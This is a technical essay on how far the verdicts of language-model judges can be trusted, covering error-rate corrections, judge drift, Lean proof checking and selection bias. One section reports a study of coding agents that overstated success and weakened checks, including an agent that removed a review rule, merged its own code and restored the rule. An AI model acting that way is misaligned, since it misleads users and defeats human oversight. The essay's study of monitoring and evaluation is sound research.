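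The denominator $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$, is the rate at which the judge passes sound traces minus the rate at which it passes flawed ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes both equally often. The correction divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator.

Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge of university proofs in QEDBench, had a false-pass rate of 74.8% and a false-fail rate of 2.5%, so its $J$ was only 0.227. Correcting for these errors lowers its pass rate from 90.2% to 68%, which matches the experts' pass rate. But if a small sample had put the false-pass rate at 70%, the corrected score would have been 73%, and at 80% it would have been 58%. The formula becomes zero divided by zero for a judge that passes everything, because its verdicts contain no information about the traces.

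#### Comparison with human labels alone

Of the 100 human-graded traces, 70 were sound, so those traces alone give an estimate of 70%, with an interval from 61% to 79%. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from the Rogan–Gladen correction, so in this example using the judge's 1,000 verdicts made the estimate slightly less precise.

Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to beat using the same labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal and half of the traces are sound, both rates must be below about 15%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chat answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the older GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

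### Prediction-powered inference

Another method gets more out of the same labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. It has three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over all the traces, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.
2. In a random sample that people have also graded, subtract the judge's verdict from the human verdict on each trace, and average these differences.
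3. Add the two averages.

In the example, the first average is 0.806. In the human-graded sample, the difference is −1 for the 12 flawed traces the judge passed, +1 for the sound trace it failed, and 0 for the other 87. The average difference is therefore −0.11, and the corrected score is 0.806 − 0.11 = 0.696.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the second step. If the judge usually agrees with people, most of the differences are 0 and a small sample is enough to estimate their average. If it often disagrees, the differences can vary more than the human verdicts, and the method does worse than human labels alone. A refined version takes a weighted average of the corrected score and the human-only score, with more weight on the human-only score when the judge is poor. At the best weight, its variance is never higher than that of the human-only score.

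| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 80.6% | 78% to 83% |
| 100 human labels alone | 70.0% | 61% to 79% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 69.3% | 58% to 80% |
| Prediction-powered | 69.6% | 62% to 77% |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 69.7% | 63% to 77% |

Rogan–Gladen gives the widest of the corrected intervals because it uses the labelled sample only to measure the judge's error rates. It does not use the sample's share of sound traces, 70 out of 100, which is also good evidence about the whole set. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give mathematical conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have strictly lower variance than Rogan–Gladen.

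Prediction-powered inference is also easier than Rogan–Gladen to use with scores. If a judge's average on a set of proofs is 5.1 out of 7, and people score a random sample an average of 0.8 points lower than the judge does, the corrected average is 4.3. Lee and colleagues extend Rogan–Gladen to several categories, but the extended method requires the probability of every possible verdict for every true grade. On a scale from 0 to 7, that means estimating 56 rates, and rare grades may not appear often enough in the sample to do so.

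### Fitting many judges at once

Jain and colleagues extended the idea behind Rogan–Gladen to their feedback on 366 student programs, where 14 models graded one another and so produced 196 pass rates. For feedback from model $i$ and judge $j$, they modelled the pass rate as

$$P_{ij} = g_i\,v_j^+ + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^-)$$

where $g_i$ is the share of the model's feedback that is valid, and $v_j^+$ and $v_j^-$ are the shares of valid and invalid feedback that the judge recognises. A computer then searches for the 42 unknown values that best fit the 196 pass rates.

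Pass rates alone aren't enough to determine how good the feedback is, because mediocre feedback graded by lenient judges can produce the same rates as good feedback graded by accurate ones. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the estimates close to the values measured on human-labelled feedback. With these labels, they can estimate a new model's score from the judges' verdicts without any new human grading.

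Without labels, the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback averaged 15.8 percentage points. With one fully labelled model, the method did about as well as the minority veto described earlier, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With five labelled models, the method's largest error was 1.2 points.

The 1.2 points is an average error, although Jain and colleagues call it a maximum. They had human labels for only six models, so they ran six tests, each time fitting the method on five models and testing it on the remaining one. The test was also fairly easy because the models were similar. Five of them gave valid feedback between 92.8% and 95.4% of the time, and the sixth 86.5%. Guessing each model's share from the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the regression.

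The method as published also needs human labels for all of a model's feedback, and grading the feedback from five of the six models took an estimated 200 person-hours. Jain and colleagues suggest that people could label only the items that judges disagree about. But this would miss about a quarter of the invalid items, which all 14 judges accepted as valid.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

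Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many traces the judge grades.

The proof depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The most that a judge can multiply the value of the labels is

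$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the graded model's accuracy, so $\tau_{\max}$ is at most 2.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 traces right, and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. In the best case, the judge catches all ten flawed traces and wrongly fails ten sound ones, so $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead passes five flawed traces and fails five sound ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25. If it passes every trace, it still gives 90 correct verdicts, but they add no information to the labels.

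The limit holds under these conditions:

- Each trace is simply right or wrong, and the judge returns pass or fail. For judges that return a probability, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model.
- The correction is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero over repeated samples.
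- The correction doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the question.
- People label a uniform random sample, which Dorner and colleagues state more explicitly in a later version of the paper. Choosing traces by type or difficulty could save more, but in their experiments it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels either.

The second condition matters most for reasoning traces. Judging can be much easier than solving, for example when the judge has a reference solution. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the graded model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

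A judge can be more accurate than the model it grades and still fall short of the higher limit. In the 1,000-trace example, the judge is right 86.6% of the time and the model only 70%, yet each human label is worth only 1.8 labels used without the judge. A current judge, Claude Opus 4.7, did little better in Grayzel's test on 200 olympiad proofs. It had a reference solution and was right 85.5% of the time, while only 28.5% of the proofs were sound. Based on its error counts, each label would be worth about 1.95. In Dorner and colleagues' own experiments, on models from 2024 or earlier, pass/fail verdicts gave values below 2 except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, returned a probability instead, the value also slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B.

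### When the graded model changes

A team would need far fewer labels if it could measure a judge's errors once and apply the correction to every new model. But a new model can change both the share of sound traces and the judge's error rates.

Rogan–Gladen can handle the first change, but prediction-powered inference can't. In the 1,000-trace example, the judge's pass rate is 10.6 points too high. Subtracting the same 10.6 points on the harder set would give 46.8%, when the true share is 30%, because the average difference depends on how many flawed traces there are for the judge to pass. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate as long as the two error rates didn't change.

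However, a judge's error rates usually change with the model being graded. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 judges on responses from 15 models. When the graded model was stronger, the judges caught far fewer of the wrong responses but still passed most of the correct ones. Weaker models made more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also caught errors by Claude, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

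*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on judges in training, reports that the share of wrong responses one judge caught without a reference solution fell from 68% to 17% as the graded model got stronger. The judge's false-pass rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. Suppose the judge also fails 5% of sound traces and 70% of the stronger model's traces are sound. The judge then passes 91.4% of all that model's traces. Correcting this score with the old false-pass rate of 32% gives 94%, which is further from the true 70% than the raw score.

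The false-fail rate also depends on how hard the problems are. The judge in that example failed 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so a harder set can change the rate even if the graded model stays the same.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a false-pass rate is a property of particular errors rather than of the judge, and that people should measure it on the graded model's own mistakes. Planted errors are still useful for testing a judge, but a score correction based on them could be badly wrong.

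#### A correction that made the ranking worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a team measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another model. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and decided whether it was accurate and led to the right answer. Fiedler treated the answer key as the truth and used a third of the questions as the labelled sample.

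On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large failed 25.4% of Gemma's correct responses but only 1.2% of Qwen's. The table shows the judge's estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Biology | 95% interval | Maths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – | +0.3 | – |
| Judge's raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 | −4.6 | −7.8 to −1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 | −8.9 | −15.6 to −3.0 |
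| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 | −3.7 | −17.6 to +8.1 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted, labels for both | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 | −0.7 | −5.0 to +3.4 |

Using Qwen's error rates for both models made the comparison worse in both subjects. When two models share the same error rates, the correction amounts to dividing the difference between their raw pass rates by $J$:

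$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A-p_B}{J}$$

For biology this is −12.7 divided by 0.382, or about −33. As long as $J$ is positive, a shared correction can make a lead larger but never reverse it. If the judge's leniency has put the wrong model first, the correction will leave it first with a bigger apparent lead.

Measuring each model's error rates separately removed this problem but gave intervals too wide to be useful in biology, because Mistral Large's $J$ on Gemma's responses was only 0.094. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly in biology but overstated Gemma's lead. The method's errors should average out over repeated random samples, so it may have overstated the lead because Fiedler used a single split of the questions.

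The biology result may be weaker evidence about judging than it seems. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also failed exactly 25.4% of Gemma 3's correct responses. Some of those responses may have contained too little reasoning once the answer was removed. Or both judges may have rejected faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer, which would count as a judging error under the answer key. Either way, error rates measured on Qwen's responses didn't apply to Gemma 3's.

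#### Which corrections need new labels

| Correction | New labels for a new model? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, old error rates | No | The judge's error rates change |
| Prediction-powered, old labels | No | The error rates or the share of sound traces change |
| Jain and colleagues' regression | No | The judges' error rates change |
| Rogan–Gladen, new error rates | Yes | $J$ is small or the sample has few flawed traces |
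| Prediction-powered, new labels | Yes | The labelled sample isn't random |

Only the three corrections that need no new labels fail when the judge's errors change. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that stable error rates are a strong assumption, and their six labelled models were too similar to test it well.

A partial remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of traces, such as short and long ones, and correct each group's score with its own rates. Lee and colleagues suggest this as future work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of correcting the score afterwards, and includes a version that lets those rates differ between groups. Grouping helps if a new model simply writes longer traces, but not if its errors are harder to spot within every group.

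Checking whether error rates have changed also requires labels from the new model, which uses up part of the saving. Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ for the two models and treating a clear difference as a strong warning against sharing a correction. Sharing can still be unsafe when there is no clear difference. In maths, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, but the shared correction still showed Qwen ahead when the two models were almost level.

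Fiedler also recommends reporting whether a judge-based score is raw or corrected, which method and how many labels the correction used, whether those labels came from the graded model, and both error rates with confidence intervals. The report should also state which sources of uncertainty the score's interval covers, since an interval that accounts only for the limited number of judged traces can be narrow and still miss the true score. When $J$ is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than switching to the method with the most favourable estimate.

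## Whether a judge's verdict may be treated as final

People treat a verdict as final when they act on it without checking it further. They often have little choice, because nobody has time to regrade every proof or read every transcript. The best argument for letting the verdict stand has four premises:

1. The judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.
2. That agreement carries over to the traces now being graded.
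3. The judge's remaining errors don't lean in a direction that matters.
4. Nothing better is available at the price.

If all four hold, replacing the judge's verdict with an expert's would introduce about as many mistakes as it removed, and it would cost more.

### Does the judge agree with experts?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a political science paper, compares models with human labellers on one task from each of 14 studies. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled 100 texts per task, all with the same instructions. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed among themselves over the same texts as the researchers did, and clearer instructions raised agreement in both groups. The researchers conclude that many disagreements come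 from ambiguous texts or rules, so we shouldn't assume that the human label is right.

Studies that use judges often report that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which labels undesirable behaviour in chat responses, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people, and 0.76 between one person and another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that its judges agreed with experts to a degree within the range seen among the experts themselves, and cites this as grounds for using the judges on the whole benchmark. In Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus of competition proofs, GPT-5 came within about a point of a second human grader.

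But many judges don't reach this level. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a panel of human annotators still agrees as well, within a small margin, when a judge replaces one of them. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each could use its best prompt. In *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), two people rated how relevant 300 tools were to a request and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.97). The judge's kappa with them was only 0.46, and ambiguity can't explain much of that gap, given how closely the two people agreed. When the judge erred, it was nearly always off by one level on a three-level scale, which is harmless for some purposes but not if the pass mark falls between those levels.

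A judge can also make different mistakes from human experts even when its agreement figures are similar to theirs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to assign one of four labels to what models did with a claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert, close to the 0.54 between two experts. But when the two experts chose the same label, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time. A kappa of 0.52 requires at least 52% raw agreement, so the judge seems to have done worse on the cases that the experts found clear. These two figures come from samples of different sizes, which may explain some of the difference. With only two labels, for whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time.

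A defender of the argument can fairly reply that these are reasons to test each judge, and that some judges will pass, but the test has to be large enough. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) accepted two judges as substitutes for graduate students after 50 items each, which is too few to show that a judge rarely makes a particular kind of mistake. Proofs also differ from political texts. Most disagreements in Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so one verdict was wrong. Even Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample first and then review the texts on which models disagree.

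### Does that agreement carry over?

If the new traces come from the same source as the validation sample, and the judge hasn't changed, its error rates should be about the same. This ordinary sampling argument is the best support for the second premise. But the source often changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it judge drift when an unchanged judge agrees less with people because it now grades different cases.

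Verdicts can become less trustworthy even if both error rates stay the same. The example judge from the first section passes 98% of sound traces and 40% of flawed ones. The table shows what happens when it grades 1,000 traces from sources of different quality.

| Sound traces in the set | Traces passed | Passed traces that are flawed | Failed traces that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 951 | 2% | 39% |
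| 70% | 806 | 15% | 7% |
| 30% | 574 | 49% | 1% |
| 10% | 458 | 79% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the judge passes 98 of the 100 sound traces and 360 of the 900 flawed ones. Nearly four in five of its passes are wrong, although someone who validated the judge on the 70% set would expect about one in seven. For only 10% of the passed traces to be flawed, the judge's false-pass rate would have to drop from 40% to about 1.2%.

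The judge's fail verdicts on that hard set are almost always right, however. A team could accept them as final and have experts read only the 458 passes, which would cut the reading by more than half but wrongly reject two sound traces. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which a model screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems and human experts then evaluated the results. It also warns that screening by a model, review by experts and checking by a proof checker support different claims.

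Researchers can adjust for the base rate if they know it, but it is often what they are using the judge to find. The judge's error rates may also change with the model being graded, as the section on corrections explains. Supporting the second premise therefore requires new human labels whenever the traces come from a substantially different source.

#### When the judge looks for something rare

When misbehaviour is rare, a judge's flags are less trustworthy than its passes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts (2%) contain serious misbehaviour, and a judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It raises 180 correct flags and 196 false ones, so about half its flags are wrong. It also flags 3.8% of all transcripts, nearly double the true rate of misbehaviour.

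In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce had Claude Opus 5 read 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and others from the lab's own work. The judge looked for two behaviours. Overselling means giving the user a false picture of success, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. In one severe case, an agent removed the rule that required a review before merging code, merged its own changes and then restored the rule.

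| Sessions flagged | SWE-chat | The lab's own |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A judge with a false-alarm rate of 2% could produce the rates of severe cases reported for SWE-chat even if no severe cases existed. To guard against this, Transluce revised its marking schemes after running them on 100 random sessions and spot-checking the severe flags, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe flag. But the study does not report a false-alarm rate or a miss rate.

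Even if every severe overselling flag in the lab's own sessions was false, the false-alarm rate there was only about 0.1%. At that rate, about 5 of the roughly 86 severe overselling flags on SWE-chat would be false.

The rate could be higher on SWE-chat, though, because it contains many more mild cases that the judge could mistake for severe ones. In the lab's sessions, the judge flagged about one in 57 overselling cases as severe. If it wrongly flagged the same share of SWE-chat's overselling cases as severe, 0.6% of sessions would have false severe flags, a third of the severe total. Most of the severe overselling flags would still be right. Monitor evasion is harder to assess, since only about 26 of the lab's sessions contained any.

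The judge may also have missed severe cases, so the true rate of severe behaviour in these sessions could be higher than reported. Under the marking schemes, the judge had to treat unknown facts as evidence against severity, and the team found it hard to catch agents that misled users by leaving something out. The reported rate also may not apply to coding in general, because one user, whose sessions contained explicit review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases (41).

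Nobody needs to treat the judge's severe flags on SWE-chat as final, because there are only about 180 and people can read every one. Finding the severe cases it missed would take more work. If 1% of the unflagged sessions contained a severe case, a reader would have to go through about 100 sessions to find one.

#### When the judge itself changes

When a judge runs on a company's servers, the company can change the model or its hidden instructions without changing the name, and users may not know. Validation done before such a change is weak evidence about verdicts given after it.

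Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from versions with known differences. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then compared the top-scoring 30% under each version.

| Judge replaced | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed | Excess over rerunning one version |
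|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 with 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 with 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The last column matters because rerunning an unchanged judge also changes part of the selection. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each and listed more defects in the flawed ones. On code reviews, it still separated good work from bad. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, and a third of the proposals crossed the cut-off. Yang and colleagues likewise found no robust gain in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next, so a newer judge isn't necessarily better.

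*Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change by giving the same judge a harsher prompt, which tells it to choose the lower score when it is undecided between two. From the scores alone, it could look as if the graded model had got worse. Regrading a fixed set of traces can distinguish the two cases. If their scores fall, the judge has changed, but if only the scores of new traces fall, the change is probably in the traces. Zhang and Yang identified the kind of change with about 200 calls on 48 proposals of known quality, though they set their thresholds after seeing some of the data.

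### Do the remaining errors lean?

If a judge's errors fall equally in both directions, they partly cancel in an average. If the judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, a team can measure that bias and correct for it. A strict judge can even be useful for choosing training examples from a million reasoning traces, because rejecting some good ones does little harm.

The objection to treating a judge's verdict as final is that the known biases are large and often harmful. The best judge of university proofs in QEDBench passed 38% of the flawed ones, and some judges favour their own wrong answers over those of other models.

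A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be biased. Suppose 10 of 100 proofs are flawed. Two experts catch all 10, but each also wrongly fails five sound proofs, a different five each, so they agree on 90 proofs. A judge that passes five of the flawed proofs and grades the rest correctly also agrees with each expert on 90, even though it misses half of the flawed proofs.

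A defender of treating the verdict as final can reply that all graders have biases, including people, and that what matters is how much harm each kind of error does. I think this reply works if someone has measured both error rates and chosen the threshold with those harms in mind, but not if the judge has only a single accuracy figure.

### Is anything better available at the price?

QEDBench needed more than 1,000 hours of expert grading for about 1,300 proofs. Automatic tests take less work, but they can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. When a judge that reads the code disagrees with the official test, the judge may therefore be right.

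This supports using a judge, but the cheapest available verdict can still be too unreliable to act on. Whether to check it depends on what a mistake would cost. If a share $q$ of passed traces is flawed, accepting a flawed trace costs $L$, and a review costs $c$ and always finds the flaw, then reviewing a pass is worthwhile when

$$qL > c$$

Suppose a review costs \$50 and accepting a flawed trace costs \$200. On the 70% set, the expected loss from accepting the example judge's pass unchecked is about \$30, less than the cost of a review, so the pass may be treated as final. On the 10% set, the expected loss is about \$157, so the same judge's pass needs a review.

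#### Proof checkers

In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean are increasingly an alternative to a judge's verdict. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own results.

Lean's verdict settles whether a formal statement is proved. Confident prose has no effect on it, and because Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, its passes stay reliable even when only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Its rejections are much less informative, because code can fail due to a mistake in the translation into Lean even when the original proof is sound.

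OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows what such a check adds. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did.

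That pattern is weak evidence by itself. One error caused all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error could easily have fallen among those by chance. The better reason to trust the check is that a complete Lean proof of the first result would have had to get past the step with the wrong sign, and a complete proof of either of the others would have had to include the faulty construction.

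Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains that the first thing left to check is whether the formal statement is the intended one. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. A more dangerous mistake would make the formal statement true but weaker than the theorem in the paper.

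For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper presents a proof of a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who saw only that the code compiled could think Lean had checked the whole result.

Reading the statement can be a large job. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog author's computer ran out of memory checking it before the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

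The checker can also have bugs. In July, Lean's developers fixed one that let malicious code make the checker accept a proof of a false statement (Lean developers, 2026). A second checker didn't have this bug, but an attacker could get a false proof past both by also exploiting a different bug in the second. These attacks need code written to exploit a bug, so they are a much smaller worry for ordinary proofs than a mismatched statement.

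A judge could compare the formal statement with the paper, but then the overall result would depend on the judge again. Lean also can't check whether the written proof is clear, or whether the trace matches how the model found the proof. Most of what judges grade, including financial reasoning and agent transcripts, has no formal statement to check.

### What different uses can bear

Even an imperfect judge may be good enough, depending on what people do with its verdicts.

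Deciding about a single trace is the most demanding use of a judge, because no other verdicts can average out a mistake. The figure that matters is the share of pass or fail verdicts, whichever the judge gave, that are wrong on similar traces. By that measure, the example judge's fail verdicts on the 10% set could be treated as final, but not its pass verdicts.

A pass rate can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, if someone knows how often each kind of error occurs and corrects for it. An uncorrected rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score two small models that coach dental hygiene students. One model's average correctness score ranged from 0.730 to 0.950 across the judges. No expert graded the responses, so we can't tell which judge was most accurate.

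A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still rank models correctly if it treats them all alike. The two coaching models' correctness scores differed by at most 0.036 under any one judge, far less than the judges differed from one another. Three judges scored one model higher on average and two scored the other higher, so DeShong and colleagues were right not to call a winner on correctness. Young's faithfulness rankings changed more, with one model dropping from first to seventh under a different classifier.

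Ranking models by a judge's verdicts also requires that the models did comparable work. In the coding-agent study, the judge found overselling in 62.2% of Claude Haiku 4.5's sessions and 17.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Transluce warns against comparing the models because users had given them different tasks. Each figure is also based on fewer than 50 sessions.

#### Selecting and training by the judge's score

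Selection is different because it doesn't let errors average out. Someone who picks the trace with the highest score tends to pick one that the judge has overrated. Suppose the true quality of traces has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and both follow a bell curve. If we keep the best-scoring of $n$ traces, its score overstates its quality by an average of

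$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\; m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve (about 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.51 for 100). If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both one point, the winner's score is too high by 1.25 points when we choose from 16 traces and by 1.77 when we choose from 100. The judge's errors average zero over all the traces, but not over the winners.

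Selection still helps in this example, because the winner is better than the average trace. Its true lead is the same 1.25 or 1.77 points, so only half of its apparent lead is false. In ProofGrader, a real case described in the section on leniency, choosing by a judge's score worked fairly well.

Picking the highest-scoring trace can go much worse when the judge has a consistent blind spot. Suppose 1% of traces contain a flaw that always earns full marks, and no other trace earns full marks. With 16 traces to choose from, the chance that the chosen trace has this flaw is 15%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. Beyond some point, generating more traces makes the chosen one worse. Training can have the same effect, since it strengthens whatever scores well and so makes the flaw more common in the next round.

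Revising work with a judge's feedback doesn't always produce gains specific to that judge. Zhang and Yang revised proposals this way over six rounds and found no moderate or large gains of that kind. But the judge's own scores rose by only 0.15, with an interval that included zero, so the revisions may not have tested the judge hard enough to expose its errors. Each judge call also started without a memory of earlier rounds, and the result may not hold for loops that keep that history or for longer training.

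Anyone who uses a judge to select outputs or train a model should measure the result some other way. Scoring the selected output again with the same judge removes the part of the score's inflation that comes from random variation, but it won't reveal a flaw that the judge consistently misses. Finding such a flaw takes a person, a formal check or a judge that misses different flaws.
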